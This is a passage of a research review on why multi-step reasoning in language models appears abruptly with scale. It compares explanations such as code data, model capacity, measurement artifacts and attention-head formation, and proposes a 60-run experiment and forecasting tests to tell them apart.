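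Benchmark averages tend to hide differences between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was generally consistent across the Pythia seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, and both had loss spikes. This is compatible with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found for single prompts, because a benchmark combines many questions and skills. Chance could produce a large jump on GSM8K only if many of its questions depended on the same skill.

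### From copying to word problems

Baherwani and colleagues tested only elementary tasks in small models. Applying their account to chain of thought means assuming that solving word problems also depends on attention patterns that are hard to learn, and that small models learn them too late. This is plausible, but the evidence from larger models is mixed.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They examined circuits only in models with up to 2.8 billion, where the heads that copy the right name in the indirect-object task formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned it about as fast as one with 160 million. So the advantage of size that Baherwani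 and colleagues saw can disappear or even reverse in larger models.

All eight GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, so an attention pattern that every size learns within the first 8 billion tokens can't explain why accuracy on three-digit addition rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Any pattern that does explain it would have to be much harder to learn. The parity task shows that such patterns exist, but nobody has shown that addition or word problems depend on them.

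Attention patterns also matter in tasks that involve meaning. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested how well Pythia models distinguish the senses of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Performance rose sharply around training steps 1,000 and 2,000, as certain heads began to attend to the word that shows which sense is meant. Removing those heads hurt performance, especially in the smallest model. The larger models kept improving long after these jumps, so the first appearance of the attention patterns explains only part of their improvement.

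The evidence closest to multi-step reasoning comes from Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*. They trained a three-layer transformer on prompts containing five chains of two facts each, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the father of C". The network had to find the end of one chain and ignore the others. In about the first 400 training steps, it learned only to pick one of the five ends at random. Around step 800, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

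By then the network had learned to follow the chain one link per layer. The first layer attached the preceding name to each name, the second found B from A, and the third found C from B. Guo and colleagues kept this mechanism but removed the guessing in a simplified model with three parameters. The sudden improvement remained, which supports their view that the mechanism caused it.

They also tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models could follow a single chain, but guessed between chains when the prompt contained more than one. A few steps of fine-tuning corrected this. Word problems are similar, because at each step the model has to pick the right numbers from several in the question. If small models often pick the wrong ones, that would help explain why their written steps were too unreliable to be useful. This is an inference, because Guo and colleagues did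 not test word problems.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) studied mathematical reasoning in pretrained models by comparing which attention heads were active in their solutions before and after post-training. During fine-tuning on worked solutions, new heads accumulated over many steps, about half of them within the first 100. During reinforcement learning, heads came and went as the reward fluctuated, and neither pattern resembles the formation of a single circuit.

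Switching off some of the new heads gave inconsistent results. Doing so lowered the AIME 2024 score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions from 30.0% to 26.6%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the smaller model solved one fewer and the larger one solved four more.

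## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

Most experiments on code, capacity or attention heads test one explanation at a time. If a model reasons better after its developers add code to its training data, it may also have a different loss and write more reliable steps, so the result can fit several explanations. To choose between them, researchers have to make a change for which the explanations predict different results.

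### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each explanation predicts multi-step reasoning will respond when researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Explanation | Continuous metric | New seed | New data mixture, equal loss | Larger model, equal loss | Fine-tuning on the target | More layers, equal parameters | Conflicts with |
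|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | – | – | Code improves reasoning | – | Helps models without code most | – | Later training as the only source; loss alone |
| Later training | – | – | Little difference after the same tuning | – | Creates or brings out the ability | – | Code as the only source |
| Capacity | Bend stays | Little change | Earlier bend with more worked problems | Better | Earlier bend, other skills suffer | No change | Measurement; loss alone |
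| Measurement | Bend disappears | Little change | – | – | Earlier bend | – | Capacity; rare skills; attention patterns |
| Sequential steps | – | Little change | – | Better if deeper | Helps written steps most | Helps direct answers most | None |
| Loss and skills | Bend stays for rare skills | Little change | No change if loss alone decides | No change | Earlier bend | No change | Capacity; measurement |
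| Attention patterns | Jump stays in each run | Large change near the threshold | Depends on practice with the pattern | More heads help | Can supply a missing pattern | Helps or hurts | Measurement |

Code and later training are possible sources of the ability, while the other five explanations address the shape of the curve. Either source is compatible with nearly any explanation of the shape, except that a strict loss theory rules out any benefit from code at equal loss. Code and later training conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the sole source, since pretraining on code could supply steps that reinforcement learning then combines. The loss and attention-pattern explanations are also compatible, because a skill in the quantization model might consist of a few attention patterns.

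An improvement in reasoning after fine-tuning is the least useful observation for telling the explanations apart, because nearly all of them predict it. The effect on other skills is more informative, because only the capacity explanation predicts that they must get worse and that the decline should be smaller in larger models.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, supply evidence for the two equal-loss columns from more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They compared each copy's loss on general text, L_text, with its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions, L_test, and found that the two follow

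L_test = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where E_text and E_test are the lowest losses the model could reach and K and κ are fitted constants. They then retrained models with one thing changed and checked whether the new copies fell on the same curve. A different training corpus moved the curve a long way, and a different tokenizer moved it moderately. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a different kind of network, hardly mattered, and neither did changing the number or width of the layers. The effect of the tokenizer means that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability as broadly as *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes.

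These results count against the theory that loss alone determines performance, and against the theory that size affects performance among models with equal loss. But the benchmarks covered common sense, science and general knowledge, and none required written steps. The curve also held on ARC-Challenge for a model that never beat chance there, so the loss on right answers can fall steadily while accuracy stays flat.

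The effect of depth is harder to isolate because adding layers can also change a model's loss. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reports that a model with 64 layers and 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion. A fair test of depth therefore has to match the models' losses as well as their sizes. Looped models make this easier because they gain depth without extra parameters. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a looped model could tell if a path connects two points in a graph. The model handled harder cases than it had trained on, while ordinary transformers barely did.

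It is less clear that existing language models use their depth this way. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that models did not use later layers for the later operations in an arithmetic problem, although they should if they computed each operation only after getting the previous result.

### Why released models cannot decide

Thousands of released models have published scores, and plotting them all is much cheaper than training new ones. Unfortunately, size, data, computation and tuning tend to change together from one release to the next. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, show how misleading this can be. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

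score = α · max(0, log(C / C₀)) + θ · N + r

where C is pretraining computation, C₀ is the threshold, α is the steepness of the rise and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, apparently because they had already trained on such tasks during pretraining. Before this fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 family looked better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model was at chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Qwen's lead therefore came from more training on such tasks, rather than from its architecture or the share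 of code in its training data.

With 64,000 practice examples, the older models' MMLU threshold also fell, from 1.3·10^22 operations to 5.6·10^20, a factor of 23. A threshold read off a graph of released models therefore depends on how much relevant practice each model had.

Post-training adds more variation in scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models and estimated, for each amount of pretraining computation, the score that only the top 2% exceed. On four of six benchmarks, this ceiling stayed nearly the same from one period to the next. On competition mathematics, it kept rising for the same amount of computation. Base models were far below the ceiling in mathematics but close to it on tests of knowledge. So training methods matter a great deal for reasoning, but the scores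 can't show whether the gains came from code, worked solutions or reinforcement learning.

### An experiment with sixty training runs

Researchers could settle much of this by training models that differ only in size, data mixture and seed. Four sizes, three mixtures and five seeds make 60 pretraining runs. Suppose the models have 250 million, 750 million, 2.25 billion and 6.75 billion parameters, or 10 billion in total, and each trains on 200 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and there are 15 runs at each size, so the cost is

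6 · 10^10 · (2·10^11) · 15 ≈ 1.8·10^23 operations

By the same estimate, this is a little over half of what the largest GPT-3 model took.

In every run, 80% of the text would be the same web pages, books and fixed amount of worked mathematics, with programs, notebooks and programming forums filtered out. The other 20% would be more web pages in the no-code mixture, programs without comments in the pure-code mixture, and notebooks and programming answers in the code-text mixture. Fixing the amount of mathematics avoids the main weakness of the 2026 experiment in which mathematical text filled part of the space left by pure code.

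The training text also needs enough mathematics for GSM8K scores to start rising within the compute of the proposed runs. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that Delphi, a series of open models built to one recipe, stays near zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 training operations. The largest run proposed here would use 8·10^21. But Limite, trained mainly on mathematical text, solved most of GSM8K with a billion parameters. A few pilot runs could find the share of mathematics at which scores start to rise between the second and third sizes.

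The models also need careful tuning, because a badly tuned small model can look like one below a threshold. *Small-Scale Experiments* varied settings such as the learning rate in models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, even the scaling law for loss was invisible or unusable, and an accurate one required 256 combinations. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The models in the 60 runs are larger, so they should be easier to tune, but each size and mixture would still need its own search, which would take more compute.

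Testers would give every saved copy of the model GSM8K problems with and without chain of thought. In both cases they would record the probability of the right answer and the exact-match score, sampling many attempts per question to catch rare successes. They would also show the model the beginning of a correct solution and check whether it gets the next step right, which directly measures the reliability of single steps. For answer-only prompting, they would have to make the model start its response with the final number, because some models write out their reasoning unasked.

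The saved copies also allow comparisons at equal loss, since a large model reaches a small model's final loss early in its own training. The result can depend on which text is used to measure loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models did better at equal loss on web text, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on program code. Models trained without code predict code badly, so testers should match losses on prose and, separately, on worked mathematics, and check that the conclusions agree.

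### How to read the results

The results for code could take two forms. Code might move the threshold, so that smaller models begin to reason, or it might raise the level, so that models already past the threshold reason better. These invented GSM8K scores show the difference:

| Parameters | No code | Code moves the threshold | Code raises the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 2 | 2 | 2 |
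| 750 million | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2.25 billion | 10 | 26 | 14 |
| 6.75 billion | 26 | 40 | 38 |

The largest models would score about the same whichever explanation is right, so the scores of the 750-million-parameter models would tell the explanations apart. On a test of 1,319 questions, a score of 10% has a standard error of less than one percentage point, so an 8-point difference would be easy to detect.

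Fu, Peng and Khot's proposal concerns chain of thought in particular, so the fairest test of it is whether code increases the gain from written steps:

G = (steps − direct, with code) − (steps − direct, without code)

If chain of thought raises the scores of models trained on code clearly more than those of models trained without code, this supports the proposal that code training is the source of step-by-step reasoning. If it raises both equally, code isn't the source, though it may still help with mathematics generally. If training on a mixture of code and text helps but training on pure code doesn't, the benefit comes from explanations or worked output rather than from the programs themselves.

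To test the later-training explanation, researchers would give all 60 models the same post-training. They would then take new problems that the tuned models often solve and check whether the base models had ever solved them by sound reasoning in 1,000 attempts. If not, post-training has created the ability. If a gap between mixtures remains after post-training, that would show that pretraining contributed something post-training didn't replace.

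The capacity explanation predicts that a large model will reason better than a small one trained on the same mixture to the same loss, while the loss theories predict that the two will reason equally well. If models trained on different mixtures to the same loss differ in reasoning ability, loss alone cannot be the explanation, but the result would fit the idea that models learn skills in order of frequency. The capacity explanation also predicts that when code is added to the mixture, the smallest models should lose some of their other skills, while the largest should learn code and keep those skills.

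The reliability of single steps is the key test of the measurement explanation. If it climbs steadily across all four sizes while exact match stays flat and then rises, scoring whole answers explains the bend in exact match. If single-step reliability also stays flat and then jumps, something inside the models has changed abruptly.

The five seeds test the account based on attention patterns, which predicts that runs near the threshold will split into successes and failures. If half of all runs at some size succeed, there is only a 6% chance that all five seeds agree. If one in ten succeeds, there is a 59% chance that all five fail, so five seeds would often miss rare successes. A single seed is much less reliable. In their addition experiments, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed that showed a sudden jump across sizes and another that showed a smooth rise. If the runs did split, researchers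 could check whether attention patterns caused the difference by transplanting them into earlier copies of the model, as Baherwani and colleagues did.

The 60 runs can't test the sequential-steps explanation, because larger models normally have more layers. Testing it would take a few extra runs with looped versions of one model size, compared at equal loss. If written steps make up for missing layers, looping should improve direct answers more than chain-of-thought answers.

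### Forecasting as a test

An explanation that correctly identifies what causes a threshold should help researchers predict where it lies before they train a model that crosses it. Researchers could add this test to the experiment by publishing forecasts based on the two smaller sizes before training the two larger ones. Those who favour the loss explanation would extrapolate the loss, and those who favour the measurement explanation would extrapolate the probability of each token. Many earlier methods were not tested this way. Wu and Lo point out that they usually included models already past the threshold when fitting the curve.

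*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found that most tasks don't improve predictably with scale. Even a predictable trend may disappear when the experimental set-up changes. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved predictably in another's, and the two set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer options. A successful forecast is therefore evidence only about the model family and testing method used.

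The most impressive forecasts for word problems come from van Adrichem and colleagues, who made the problems easier by degrees. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, or the whole solution with some words masked, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each token. They then fitted one formula to all the scores:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

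Here C is the logarithm (base 10) of training computation, H is the amount of help, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). F is the flat score before the threshold, A and B set the top and bottom of the S-shaped curve, and all the constants are fitted. One unit of help has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in computation. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

This method used Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the accuracy of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation. Without hints, the Delphi models all scored close to zero. The forecast based on their scores with hints from the stronger model was within 3 points of the true accuracy, 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to their scores without hints was 13 points too low. Across GSM8K, AIME and a very hard exam called HLE, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points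 to 4.3.

This is good evidence that small models make gradual progress on GSM8K that the usual score doesn't show. If a completely new mechanism had appeared between 10^20 and 10^23 operations, small models' scores with hints would probably not have predicted the result so well. Averaging several runs with different seeds at most sizes cut the mean error on Delphi from 10.2 points to 3.3. But van Adrichem and colleagues had only one model at the largest size, and it already existed when they made the forecast. The method also needs worked solutions, and the most accurate version needs a stronger model that uses the same tokenizer.

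Other researchers replace accuracy with a proxy, a measure that improves sooner. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 was noisy and tended to fall with more training, although larger models improved. They instead measured how well the small model predicted a leading model's written reasoning, giving more weight to tokens to which the leading model assigned higher probability. Across six benchmarks, this measure tracked the scores of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models better than accuracy or token edit distance did. The small and large models had trained on the same data.

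That condition seems to be important. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used the same measure to rank 18 reasoning models from six families, and the correlation with their actual rankings on six difficult benchmarks was only 0.33. Loss on web text did about as badly, at 0.36. Patel and colleagues also combined 80 measures of a model's next-token predictions on an expert's solution, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. They chose the weights using four benchmarks and reached a correlation of 0.81 on the other two. In a separate test within training runs, their proxies halved the error in forecasting performance across an 18-fold increase in computation.

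A forecast can also be accurate without explaining why scores improve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the score histories of other models. Given the first 20% of a training run, it predicted later scores on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on loss. It also used the model's probabilities for 256,000 separate tokens. A version that received only the average probability did worse on eight of the ten main benchmarks than a version that received no probabilities. Averaging evidently discards useful detail, as one would expect if a model's skills improve at different times, but the network's predictions don't show which skills matter. The ten benchmarks also didn't include multi-step word problems.

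*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) provides the closest link between a forecast and a mechanism. Howe used the formation of the previous-token head, which an induction head depends on, as a warning that a model would soon be able to copy repeated sequences. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds, this ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier and predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability almost perfectly (correlation 0.977). A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

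Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. Changing the learning rate or batch size altered the delay, but the ability still tended to appear at about 1.19 times the warning's step number. A rule based on this ratio succeeded five times out of five in another blind test.

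Howe also built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and trained 10 models on it that could not learn induction. The warning gave a false alarm in all 10. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed the false alarms. These results support the view that learning attention patterns causes some jumps, and that chance affects when they happen. But they concern one simple ability in very small models. Most abilities, including solving word problems, have no known precursor, and developers of the largest models usually have only one run to study.
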